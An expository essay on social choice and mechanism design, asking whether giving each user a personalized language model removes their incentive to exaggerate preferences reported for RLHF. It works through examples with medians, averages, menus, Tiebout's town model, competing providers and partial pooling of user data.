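# Whether personalization removes incentives to misreport preferences to a shared AI model

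## Why people exaggerate to a shared model, and what personalization changes

A large language model is a set of numbers, called weights, which a company fixes during training and then runs for everyone who uses its product. Users of such a *shared model* disagree about how long its answers should be, how much it should hedge, and whether it should tell someone that their business plan is bad. Companies settle part of this by collecting evidence of what people like and training the weights on it, which gives each person who supplies evidence a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants slightly shorter answers, and suspects that most others want longer ones, can claim to want very short ones to move the shared result closer to their own taste.

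In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for turning people's stated wishes into a decision, such evidence is called a *report*. A report may be a setting, an instruction, a thumbs-up or ordinary behavior that the system records. To *misreport* is to give a report that differs from one's true preference in order to get a better result. People most often misreport by exaggerating.

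*Personalization* covers any method that makes the model follow the preferences of the user it is currently serving. Each person then uses their own *instance* of the model, which combines the shared weights with that person's settings, memory or small add-on weights. If everyone steers their own instance, they seem to gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. Whether that holds depends on how companies build personalized systems and on what their users care about.

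### Three users and one bluntness setting

Suppose three users share an assistant whose bluntness can be set from 0 (never says anything unwelcome) to 10 (spares nobody's feelings). They want 2, 5 and 8, and the provider sets it to the average of their requests. If all three ask honestly, the setting is 5. The user who wants 8 can get a closer result by asking for 10, which raises the average to about 5.67.

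The first user can respond by asking for 0, which brings the average back to 5. The two lies cancel out, but a provider reading the requests would now think its users are far more divided than they are. With slightly different wishes, the lies don't cancel out. If the three users want 2, 6 and 8, honest requests average 5.33. Once the outer two ask for 0 and 10, the middle user can also exaggerate, asking for 8 to get exactly the 6 they want.

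Exaggerating doesn't help if the requests are combined by taking the median, the middle one of the three. If the users want 2, 5 and 8, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 whether the third user asks for 8, 10 or anything else above 5. That user can move it only by asking for less than 5, which moves it further from the 8 they want. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show the same contrast using ratings of a chatbot's response. One evaluator thinks the response deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. By rating it 0, that evaluator lowers the average from 5 to 4, while the median remains 6.

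The argument assumes that users' preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each user has a favorite point on the scale and likes the result less the further it moves from that point in either direction. Someone who wants either brutal honesty or total tact, and hates everything between, would violate this assumption. Conitzer and colleagues cite 1980 work by the economist Hervé Moulin for the result. On a single scale like this one, the median and its close relatives (medians that count a few fixed extra ballots along with the real ones) are the only rules that use just people's favorite points, treat everyone alike, never choose a point when another would suit someone better and no one worse, and give no one a reason to lie.

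The median ignores how much each person cares. It is also defined along a single dimension, while an assistant's behavior varies along many.

### Strategyproofness and its limits

A rule under which no one can ever do better by misreporting is *strategyproof*. Write $t_i$ for what user $i$ truly wants, $r_i$ for some other report they might give, $r_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, $f$ for the rule and $u_i$ for user $i$'s satisfaction with the outcome. The rule is strategyproof if

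$$u_i(f(t_i, r_{-i})) \ge u_i(f(r_i, r_{-i}))$$

for every user, every false report and every combination of reports from the others. This is a demanding standard. Honesty has to be a best choice even for a user who knows exactly what everybody else has asked for.

Few voting rules ensure that nobody can gain by voting insincerely. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) confirmed an old conjecture that no significant voting system can rule out strategic voting if chance plays no part in it. Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently. In its usual form, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any rankings voters might hold and can produce at least three different outcomes. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or somebody will sometimes gain by voting insincerely.

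The theorem doesn't rule out the median because single-peaked preferences exclude most rankings. For example, nobody who wants an 8 prefers a 2 to a 5. Drawing one user at random and doing what they want also avoids the theorem, as does using payments. All three approaches appear in work on language models.

### How exaggeration pays in training

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons, and companies rarely ask people for a rating from 0 to 10. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely an annotator is to choose the higher-scoring response. Engineers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving too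 far from the original model.

When annotators disagree, a single score per response has to strike some balance between them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with plenty of data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that credits each option with its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for RLHF and shows, as a corollary, that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

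A small election shows how. Five annotators rank a blunt, a middling and a gentle answer, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Three put middling first and blunt second. The other two put blunt first and middling second, so middling wins by 8 points to 7. If those two now push middling into last place, below the gentle answer that they actually like least, it falls to 6 and blunt wins. (If only one of them does it, the two answers tie.)

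*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a more commercial setting, in which several groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, share the cost of training one model. Each group submits its own reward model, a function that assigns a value to every possible response. The provider then trains the model to maximize the total value across groups, weighted by their size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. This formulation covers many commonly used objectives.

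Under such objectives, a group that likes some responses better than others, and sees at least a little value in every one, can always gain by understating the value of the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report. Depending on how the provider scales the reports, the group may also overstate the value of its favorite. Training then shifts probability toward the responses the group prefers. The group is acting like the user who wants an 8 and asks for 10, but in many more dimensions. If the least-liked response is already worth nothing to the group, this strategy fails, but Sun and colleagues show that some other false report helps the group under a condition they expect to hold nearly always. They also found misreports that helped the group in experiments with trained language models.

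The proposed remedy is to charge each group for the loss that its report imposes on the others, which makes honesty the best strategy again. That could work among hospitals splitting the cost of a shared model, but it's hard to picture for people rating a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up button.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harm misreporting can do in a setting without payments. In its model, each of $k$ labelers values responses according to a weighted sum of known features. The paper shows that labelers can manipulate two recent methods designed for people who disagree. For one of these methods, it constructs a case in which a single labeler, who disagrees sharply with all the others, falsely reports a very strong preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeler, cares about. This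 gives the labeler so much influence over training that the group's average satisfaction falls to nearly zero, although a policy that served the group well was available.

Switching to a strategyproof method also has a drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any such method must in the worst case perform only $1/k$ as well as the best policy for the group. The proof turns a training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeler's preferences or choose between two fixed options. The first goes badly when everyone else's preferences oppose that labeler's, and the second when nobody likes either option.

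These are worst cases, and the same paper proposes a method to avoid them. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks the policy that does best on a cautious estimate based on those medians. A labeler gains less by lying as each labeler supplies more comparisons, and with enough labelers and data the policy approaches the best one. But the method assumes that training can change each feature independently. Traits trade off (an answer can't be both very short and full of caveats), so the assumption looks optimistic for language.

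*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging result. Under its assumptions, a model trained by ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as choosing a labeler at random for each question and answering as that labeler would. Labels normally carry some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, because people choose more consistently when they care more. As labelers become perfectly consistent, that information disappears. At that limit, a labeler who prefers the blunter of two answers can report that preference but can't exaggerate its strength, and RLHF is strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by misreporting.

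This is compatible with the Borda result because the two describe different last steps. The model that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze answers in proportion to the votes, so a false label on one question only makes the answers to that question worse for the person who lied. The usual pipeline goes on to train the model to favor the highest-scoring answers, and Halpern and colleagues point out that even a small gap in scores can then shift a lot of probability. When the top answer gets most of the probability, people can gain by falsely rating a rival to their favorite low. The strategyproof limit also assumes that the training questions match those in use, and it lets a majority that barely cares outweigh a minority with strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper bound in theory, but it was limited in their four datasets of human choices, which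 ranged from kidney allocation to chatbot responses.

A designer can suppress exaggeration to a shared model by discarding information about how much people care, by charging them, or by accepting a result that may serve the group poorly. Each approach has drawbacks that personalization appears to avoid.

### The case for personalization, and who makes it

The strongest form of the claim is that if each user gets an instance that follows only that user's report, honesty is the best policy for everyone and no welfare is lost. The three users set their own assistants to 2, 5 and 8. A shared model set to the average or the median would leave two of them three points from the setting they want, but with their own assistants all three get what they want. If the user who wants 8 asks for 10, they get 10, which only makes their own assistant worse.

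The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because the outcome is now a list of three settings, and each user cares about only one of them and decides it alone. Every user is in effect a dictator over their own instance. Their choice affects no one else, so it avoids the problem with dictatorship in a shared model, which is that it ignores everyone else's preferences. The $k$-fold loss disappears for the same reason.

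This argument is attractive but surprisingly hard to find in print. The closest thing to it in the older literature is *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which proposes that a future superintelligent AI give each person a simulated world fitted to their own values. The AI would then not have to merge incompatible preferences, which Yampolskiy considers the hardest part of aligning AI with many people at once. He calls the arrangement "strictly superior" for everybody except those who want others to be served worse. But he assumes that the AI can learn each person's values accurately without anyone having to report them, so he doesn't address false reports.

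*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for personalization. Gârbacea starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining rankings that is related to Gibbard–Satterthwaite. She concludes from it that no way of merging diverse preferences is neutral, though she grants that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. In her view, personalization serves people with unusual tastes much better and takes nothing from the majority. None of the six objections she answers is about users misreporting to models, and the one about manipulation concerns models manipulating their users.

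Companies make similar arguments. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) proposed an assistant "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society", in response to complaints about bias and the danger of one company's judgment governing everybody. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) described settings for an assistant's traits and manner of speaking, and said that "there's no single experience with ChatGPT". Both posts defend customization because it is useful and respects differences of opinion, and neither argument involves incentives to report preferences truthfully.

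Researchers who study misreporting mostly assume a single shared model. Sun and colleagues mention separate models for each person or group, but set them aside as often impractical because of computing demands and privacy. The computing objection has weakened: Gârbacea points to a system that serves thousands of small sets of add-on weights from one graphics processor. Conitzer and colleagues come closest to connecting misreporting with personalization. They discuss strategic voting, and two sections later they compare building several AI systems to a dinner party that splits up so that each group can go to the restaurant it likes. They see the split as a way to avoid leaving the minority with a meal it dislikes. They don't mention that it would also remove the incentive to lie about preferences, and they worry that separate systems would divide people or come into conflict with one another.

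The claim is therefore mostly implied. It follows naturally from combining research on why people lie to a shared model with research on why each person should have their own. As a result, researchers have largely not examined the conditions under which it holds.

### Where a report acts

In an actual product, a user's reported preferences can have effects in three places, rather than only on one assistant, as assumed in the argument.

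The first is the user's own instance. The person who wants a bluntness of 8 writes "be direct with me" in the settings, and their assistant becomes more direct.

Feedback can also change the shared weights. If the same person gives a thumbs-up to a harsh answer and the company adds that rating to its training data, the next version of the model is slightly harsher for everybody. The change is clearest in the model's *default* behavior, which is what users get if they haven't customized anything. Because the default averages people's feedback, each person again has a reason to exaggerate by asking for a 10.

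Finally, a report can affect the *bounds*, the limits on how far any user can steer their own instance. If the provider caps bluntness at 7, a user who wants 8 can't get it. If the provider then asks the public where to set the cap, as OpenAI's 2023 post suggested for hard limits in general, that user again has a reason to exaggerate. A single act can have more than one of these effects. A thumbs-up may tune the user's own assistant, train the shared model, or both, and the user often can't tell which.

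## The conditions under which a personal model leaves no reason to misreport

A user who wants a bluntness of 8 and has their own assistant gains nothing by asking for 10. This seems obvious because the example relies on several unstated assumptions about the assistant and the user.

Call the set of behaviors that a user can obtain, while everyone else's reports stay as they are, that user's *menu*. If a slider runs from 0 to 10 and controls one person's assistant, the menu is every setting from 0 to 10. Honesty is then a best choice if four conditions hold:

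- *Fixed menu*: the user's report can't change what is on their menu.
- *Faithful choice*: the system delivers the item on the menu that the user's report ranks highest.
- *Own instance only*: the user cares how their own instance behaves and is indifferent to everyone else's.
- *Single use*: the report does nothing except choose from the menu.

The proof is short. Let $M$ be the menu, $t$ the user's true preference, $a(r)$ the behavior they get after reporting $r$, and $u$ their satisfaction. Since the menu is fixed, every report, true or false, yields something in $M$. Since the choice is faithful, the honest report yields the item in $M$ that the user likes best. Therefore

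$$u(a(t)) \ge u(a(r)) \quad \text{for every report } r.$$

*Own instance only* and *single use* let us write satisfaction as $u(a)$, which depends only on the behavior of the user's own assistant.

The proof doesn't depend on single-peaked preferences, unlike the one for the median. It holds for any number of other users, whatever they report. But it shows only that a lie can't help, and people may still report carelessly or not know what they want.

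### How each condition can fail

Suppose a provider gives each user their own bluntness slider but keeps every assistant within two points of the average request. With honest requests of 2, 5 and 8, the average is 5 and the permitted range is 3 to 7, so the user who wants 8 gets 7. If that user asks for 10, the average rises to 5.67 and the top of the range to 7.67, which is closer to the 8 they want. The user has a personal assistant but still has a reason to exaggerate, because their request moves the range.

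The provider could remove this incentive by calculating each user's range only from other people's requests. The other two requests average 3.5, so the user who wants 8 now gets a range from 1.5 to 5.5, and ends up at 5.5 whether they ask for 8 or 10. They no longer have a reason to lie, but they are worse off than before because the range they can't influence ends further from 8.

Faithful choice fails if the system responds too weakly to requests. Suppose an assistant has a default of 5 and moves only three quarters of the way toward whatever its user asks for. A request for 8 produces 7.25 and a request for 9 produces 8, so a user who wants 8 has a reason to ask for 9. This lie is fairly innocent, since it only corrects for the weak response and doesn't affect anyone else's assistant. But users who haven't learned to exaggerate get results too close to the default, and the provider's record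 of requests overstates what people want.

The *own instance only* condition is stronger than the argument needs. Someone may wish that everybody's assistant were gentler, but if their report affects only their own assistant, lying won't bring that about. Preferences about other people's assistants matter when reports can affect those assistants, or when what one user wants depends on what another has. For example, a negotiator who wants an assistant slightly blunter than the other side's has no single best request, because the right one depends on what the other side asked for.

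The single-use condition fails whenever somebody else acts on the report. An employee who likes blunt feedback might choose a tactful setting because their employer can read it. The setting then affects both how the assistant behaves and what the employer thinks of the employee, who may accept a worse assistant to make a better impression.

### Every strategyproof rule works through menus

The proof gives one recipe for making honesty safe. A more general theorem implies that there is no other kind. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it offers each person a menu that depends only on the other people's reports, and then delivers the outcome that the person's own report ranks highest on that menu. If $v_{r_i}(x)$ is how much someone with the preferences reported in $r_i$ would like outcome $x$, the rule $f$ must satisfy

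$$f(r) \in \arg\max_{x \in M_i(r_{-i})} v_{r_i}(x)$$

for every person $i$ and every set of reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a version of this for AI alignment. In their version, an outcome is a list of numbers summarizing the average effect of a model's choices, and a person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. They credit the argument to Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*.

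The short proof above shows that people can't gain by lying if they get their favorites from menus they can't change. Conversely, every strategyproof rule works this way. Under such a rule, the set of outcomes one person could bring about by changing their report depends only on the other people's reports, so it can serve as that person's menu. If an honest report ever produced something worse than the best item on the menu, the person could gain by switching to the report that produces the best item, and the rule wouldn't be strategyproof.

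A menu assembled this way can't change with its owner's report, because it already contains the result of every possible report. Any flaw in a rule therefore counts as a failure of faithful choice, even if it began with a range that changed with the report, like the two-point limit above. Keeping the conditions separate is still useful when looking at real products, because different engineers may set the range of allowed behavior and build the system that picks from it.

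For the three users and their shared assistant, the table gives each user's menu when the other two report honestly, and that user's favorite item on it.

| True wish | Median: menu and favorite | Average: menu and favorite | Own assistant: menu and favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 to 8; favorite 5 | 4.33 to 7.67; favorite 4.33 | 0 to 10; favorite 2 |
| 5 | 2 to 8; favorite 5 | 3.33 to 6.67; favorite 5 | 0 to 10; favorite 5 |
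| 8 | 2 to 5; favorite 5 | 2.33 to 5.67; favorite 5.67 | 0 to 10; favorite 8 |

A shared assistant can have only one setting, so a strategyproof rule must choose a setting that is every user's favorite from their own menu. The median does this, because each of the three users' favorite from their menu is 5. The average of the honest reports is also 5, but two of the users could have obtained a setting they like better by misreporting.

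This coincidence is hard to arrange in general. Barberà and Peleg prove a counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for people who may hold any continuous preferences (roughly, small changes in the outcome only slightly change how much they like it). When there are more than two possible outcomes, only dictatorships escape manipulation. A dictatorship satisfies the menu theorem because the dictator's menu contains every outcome and everyone else's contains only the dictator's choice.

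Personalization gives everybody the dictator's menu for their own assistant, so people's favorites no longer have to agree. This makes personal assistants an easy special case of the problem of describing all strategyproof rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues call a complete, explicit description a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite number of options. They don't pursue this special case. They mention separate add-on weights for each person only as a way to let a randomly drawn person decide for everyone.

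### Settings, memory and personal weights

A bluntness slider or a written instruction such as "be direct with me" comes closest to meeting all the conditions, if the company stores it with the user's account and never trains on it. The menu is whatever the shared model can do in response to instructions, and one user's instruction doesn't change the model. As long as nobody else reads the setting, its only use is to shape the model's responses to that user.

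Faithful choice is the weak point, because a model may follow an instruction only partly. Someone who asks an assistant to be direct, and still gets three compliments before the criticism, will probably ask for brutal honesty next time. That request overstates what the user wants, but the user is still choosing the behavior they like best from a fixed set, and the choice doesn't change anyone else's assistant. Whether this counts as misreporting is partly a matter of definition. If users learn how the model responds to different wordings, "brutal honesty" becomes the way to request the level of directness they actually want.

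Stored memory is harder to assess because much of what the system treats as a report is ordinary conversation. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, note that many consumer chatbots keep memories across conversations and can also profile users in other ways, such as through browser history. People don't usually talk or browse to configure an assistant. If a user asks for a gentle way to give a grieving friend bad news, the system may infer that the user likes gentleness and soften its later answers to them. To prevent this, the user might phrase the request more coldly or take it elsewhere. The single-use condition fails here, even though no information left the user's account, because the same words have to get a good answer now and steer the assistant later.

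Faithful choice is also doubtful with memory, since the system has to guess preferences from things the user never meant as evidence. The menu stays fixed if users can read, correct and delete what the system has stored, because they can then always get back to any behavior that was available at the start. Without those controls, one conversation can limit what the same person can get later.

To personalize a model further, engineers can freeze the shared weights and train a small add-on of extra weights on one user's data, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The system loads the add-on when that user opens the product. The menu is the set of behaviors that an add-on of this size can produce on top of the shared model. It stays fixed as long as the company doesn't use that user's data to change the shared weights or the permitted range.

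Training on one person's ratings doesn't guarantee a faithful choice, though. A few dozen ratings leave a lot of room for error, so engineers have good reason to keep the add-on close to the shared model to avoid fitting noise. If honest ratings move the assistant only part of the way toward what a user wants, the user may rate answers more harshly than they feel, for the same reason that a user of the sluggish slider asks for a 9. Filling the gaps with data from other users, known as *partial pooling*, also makes the result depend on other people's reports. Single use depends on company policy, since a firm that collects ratings for a personal add-on can also use them to train the shared model.

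*Own instance only* depends on the people who use a product, so no design can guarantee it.

### Towns as an early form of personalization

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1950s with *public goods*, such as national defense, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. If a government taxes residents according to how much they say they value a public good, each resident has a reason to understate that value and hope the others will pay. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). He concluded that no decentralized system of prices could determine the best level of such goods.

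Taxpayers understate their wishes because reporting a strong wish costs them money, while people rating a shared chatbot overstate their opinions because they pay nothing for reporting strong ones. In both cases, each person's report helps set something that everyone has to share.

Tiebout (1956) answered in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that the problem needn't arise for services that towns provide. Towns differ in their schools, beaches, parks and taxes, and a family can move to the one that suits it. Parents might choose a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else might look for one with a municipal golf course. Moving, or failing to move, reveals what people want, so nobody has to ask them. Tiebout compared a family going to a town to a shopper going to a market where the prices are already set.

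Most of Tiebout's assumptions correspond to one of the four conditions. Towns don't adapt their taxes and spending to the people who arrive, so each family chooses from a fixed menu. People know what every town offers and can move freely among a large number of them, so they get the one they like best. What one town does has no effect on its neighbors, which corresponds to *own instance only*. Tiebout also assumes that everyone lives on dividends. If people had to move for work, their choice of town would reflect employers as much as schools, and it would no longer have a single use.

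Tiebout relaxed some of these assumptions himself. A town gains when its neighbor sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbor neglects law enforcement, and he thought that towns might need to provide some services jointly if such effects were large enough. Moving is also expensive. If lifeguards win higher wages and taxes rise in beach towns, residents who hardly use the beach must decide whether lower taxes elsewhere are worth the trouble of moving. The higher the cost of moving, the less accurately people's locations reflect what they want.

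Tiebout also described an extreme version with an unlimited number of towns, some with only one resident, in which everyone would find a perfect match. He dismissed this as a trite solution that amounted to "making each person his own municipal government", and said that it was not even a first approximation of reality. A town needs land, a beach and enough taxpayers to support them. In his main example, the right population is 13,000 people on 500 yards of beach, and a town with 600 yards can't serve twice as many. Towns of one are much more practical in software, because a provider can store a separate instruction for each user at little cost, and changing an instruction is much easier than moving house.

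In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) built a rigorous version of Tiebout's influential theory and proved that it has an efficient equilibrium, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But the proof needs very special assumptions, which in Bewley's words make local public goods "essentially private". He then gave examples in which more general assumptions leave the model with no equilibrium or an inefficient one, and concluded that Tiebout's idea doesn't lead to a satisfactory general theory. *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* likewise finds that competition among towns is efficient only under fairly restrictive assumptions. Otherwise there may be the wrong number of towns, the wrong people in each, or the wrong services on offer.

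Bewley's criticism is damaging for a theory of towns, because roads, schools and police are hard to make private, but it does much less harm to the case for personal assistants. How bluntly an assistant speaks to one person is close to a private good, and the four conditions largely describe what makes it private. The criticism is serious again wherever an assistant's behavior stops being private, for example when users' reports also train the shared weights or when one person's assistant affects somebody else.

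The parallel has other limits. Bewley asked whether an equilibrium exists and is efficient, not whether people have a reason to lie. If three personal assistants were all capped at a bluntness of 4, nobody would have a reason to lie, but two of our three users would be unhappy. A family's choice of town also reveals less about its preferences than Tiebout's market comparison suggests, because the family can choose only among the towns that exist. Finally, unlike Tiebout's towns, a personalized assistant may keep adjusting to its user's behavior, which gives the user a reason to consider how their current behavior will affect the assistant later.

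### What competition between providers adds

All of this assumes that the provider wants to deliver what each user asks for. Collina and colleagues drop that assumption and still find a strong argument for personalization. In their setup, several AI providers have their own aims, such as selling a sponsor's drug. Each provider commits in advance to how its model will converse. Each user then picks a provider, has a conversation and makes a decision, such as which drug to prescribe.

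The paper compares two versions of this market. In the personalized version, a provider can set different conversational behavior for each user. In the anonymous version, it must offer everyone the same behavior, as with a model that anybody can download. The benchmark is what a user would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the relevant providers know.

The main theorem is that, with personalization, every user does nearly as well as this benchmark in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own behavior. The theorem requires a condition called *weak market alignment*. Each provider's interests must split into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's interests must be roughly a nonnegative weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user. No single provider has to share the user's aims. A doctor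 might consult assistants from rival drug makers, each of which favors its own products, and still do well if those biases together cover what the doctor cares about. The guarantee weakens as the weighted sums match users' interests less closely.

Suppose the doctor was doing clearly worse than the benchmark. Any of the relevant providers could offer this doctor the benchmark behavior without changing anything for other customers, and the doctor would accept. If the market is in equilibrium, no provider gains from making this offer. But the doctor's interests are a weighted sum of the providers' interests, so if none of them gains, the doctor can't gain much either. This contradicts the assumption that the doctor was doing clearly worse than the benchmark.

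The argument fails when everyone gets the same behavior, because a provider can no longer help one user without also helping the rest. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which users get no help as a result. As an illustration, suppose two users each either name which of 20 equally likely facts is true or abstain. A correct answer is worth 1 and abstaining is worth 0.1, so users abstain rather than guess blindly, which is worth 0.05 on average. Both providers know the answer. Each wants one of the users to get it right, but wants even more for the other to abstain. Since telling one user means telling both, the providers can settle into telling neither, and both users get 0.1 instead of 1.

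Existing users in the personalized market also keep the same guarantee when someone with unusual preferences joins. In the anonymous market, a newcomer can change what a provider wants to reveal to everybody. In the paper's example, the provider stops sharing information when a second user arrives, and the original user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the alignment conditions are realistic by treating demographic groups in American opinion surveys as users and existing language models as providers. Weighted combinations of several models matched a group's answers much better than the best single model did, and the match improved as they added models. Some groups remained harder to match than others, and "very conservative" respondents were consistently the hardest among the political groups. This is fairly weak evidence for the theory because it measures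 average errors, while the theorems depend on worst cases, and because the models weren't competing for users.

The main theorem doesn't address misreporting, because users never tell providers what they want. Providers choose a separate way of conversing for each user, and the model assumes they already know what suits each user. A real provider has to learn this from settings, ratings and conversations.

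The paper comes closest to the question in a proof about the anonymous market. It shows that a provider could recover personalization by first asking users who they are, then continuing with the conversation best suited to the person named. Users could lie, but none has a reason to, because the conversation under their own name is by definition the best one available to them. As in the menu argument, the provider offers a fixed set of conversations, each user gets the one they pick, and nobody else's choice affects it.

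That safety depends on what the provider does with the answer. Collina and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a lone provider with private channels can exploit each person separately by tailoring what it discloses. In their own model, competition prevents this. Where competition is weak, a user may have a reason to misreport that is unrelated to other users. A patient who tells a drug maker's assistant that they worry about side effects might get reassurance about the company's product instead of the comparison with a rival's product that they wanted.

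## Why personal models that learn from other users still reward exaggeration

Fitting a reward model usually takes thousands of comparisons, and hardly anyone will answer that many questions about how they like a chatbot to talk. Engineers therefore rely on partial pooling, which supplements one user's few answers with other people's data.

Pooling data across users makes personal models usable, but it violates *faithful choice*, because a user who reports honestly gets something between what they want and what others want.

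### What personal models borrow

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, divide each user's reward model into a shared part and a personal part. A shared network, trained on everybody's comparisons, describes each response with a short list of numbers. These might track something like bluntness or length, though the network works out for itself what to measure. A personal vector then records how much one user cares about each number. User $i$'s reward for a response $y$ is

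$$r_i(y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(y)$$

where $\psi(y)$ is the shared list and $\theta_i$ is the personal vector. For a newcomer, the system keeps $\psi$ fixed and estimates only $\theta_i$, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning from scratch how responses differ.

The paper's error bound has two parts. The first comes from $\psi$, which represents the qualities people disagree about, and it shrinks as anyone in the population supplies more comparisons. The second comes from $\theta_i$, which represents where user $i$ stands on those qualities, and it shrinks only with user $i$'s own comparisons.

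Park and colleagues also study a coarser method that sorts users into clusters and trains one model for each. Using more clusters fits people more closely but leaves less data per cluster. Members of a cluster still share a model, so each has a reason to exaggerate, even though the group is smaller.

Park and colleagues address misreporting only where they merge everyone's preferences into a single model. In their example, one labeler gives the first of two answers a 60% chance of being better, and all the others give it 20%. The merging rule takes the lowest probability any labeler gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 33%. If the lone labeler claims 87% instead, the merged figure rises to 60%, which is what that labeler wanted. Park and colleagues remove this incentive with the same kind of charge that Sun and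 colleagues propose. Their personalized method has no such safeguard and assumes that users' answers are honest but noisy.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions learned from many people. A new user compares pairs of responses, chosen to reveal the most about that user's weights. About 10 answers give a useful fit, and 15 well-chosen pairs worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Separate models for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well. In a trial, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons to train the system and 15 to test it. They preferred the personalized reply to the default reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time.

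With so few answers, the fitted weights can easily become extreme, so Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large personal weights. The penalty pulls each user's weights toward zero, which would describe someone with no preferences.

Several methods from 2026 use data from other users to give each personal model a better starting point. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also give each user a weighted mix of shared reward functions, but learn from many users which starting weights adapt best after a few examples. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, group users whose training updates are compatible. Each group then learns a common starting point, which each member adapts with 20 examples. In an early test with 15 users, the resulting models scored 0.820 on a measure of how well they balanced competing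 goals, such as helpfulness and honesty, compared with 0.728 for models trained only on each user's own data.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents CODuel, a system that chooses among six tutoring styles, such as rigorous proofs or guiding questions. CODuel learns from earlier students how preferences tend to vary, uses this as its starting estimate for each new student, and updates the estimate after each of 24 comparisons. The paper measures how far the displayed answers fell short of the best ones available, excluding the shortfall that no method could avoid. CODuel's shortfall was 23% to 26% smaller than that of a version that learned about each student separately. Language models played all the students, so the result is evidence about learning from other users' choices, not about what real students like.

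### How pooling rewards exaggeration

A single slider is enough to show the incentive. Suppose an assistant's bluntness is a blend of its user's report $r_i$ and the average of everyone else's reports, $m_{-i}$:

$$a_i = w\,r_i + (1-w)\,m_{-i}$$

If reports are honest but noisy, statistics gives a sensible value for the weight $w$. Let $T$ be the variance of people's true tastes and $E$ the variance of the error in one report. Then

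$$w = \frac{T}{T+E}$$

so the system trusts individuals more when people differ a lot and report accurately. With $T = 6$ and $E = 4$, the user's own report gets a weight of 0.6. Tastes then typically lie about 2.4 points from the average, and a report typically misses the user's true taste by 2.

Suppose the others' reports average 5. A user who wants 8 and says so gets $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 5 = 6.8$. If they ask for 10, they get exactly 8. In general, a user with true wish $t_i$ does best to report

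$$r_i = t_i + \frac{1-w}{w}\,(t_i - m_{-i})$$

which here means adding two thirds of the distance between their wish and the others' average. On a scale from 0 to 10, this user's menu runs from 2 to 8 whatever they report. The setting they want is on the menu, but an honest report doesn't select it.

The sluggish assistant created the same incentive, but its default was fixed. Here, other users' reports determine the point the system pulls toward, so if everyone exaggerates, each user is responding to the others' exaggerations.

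On a scale with no ends, this works out surprisingly well. Each user picks a report that makes $w\,r_i + (1-w)\,m_{-i}$ equal to $t_i$. Averaging that equation over all users, and writing $\bar r$ for the average report and $\bar t$ for the average wish, gives

$$w\,\bar r + (1-w)\,\bar r = \bar t, \quad \text{so} \quad \bar r = \bar t.$$

The exaggerations in opposite directions cancel out, so the average report is still accurate, and everyone gets exactly the setting they want. Only the spread of the reports is wrong. With many users, each report is $1/w$, or about 1.67, times as far from the average as the user's actual preference.

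The false spread matters if the provider uses it to set $w$. The variance of tastes would appear to be 16.7 when it is really 6. If the error in reports stays the same, the formula then raises $w$ from 0.6 to about 0.81, which gives individual reports too much weight.

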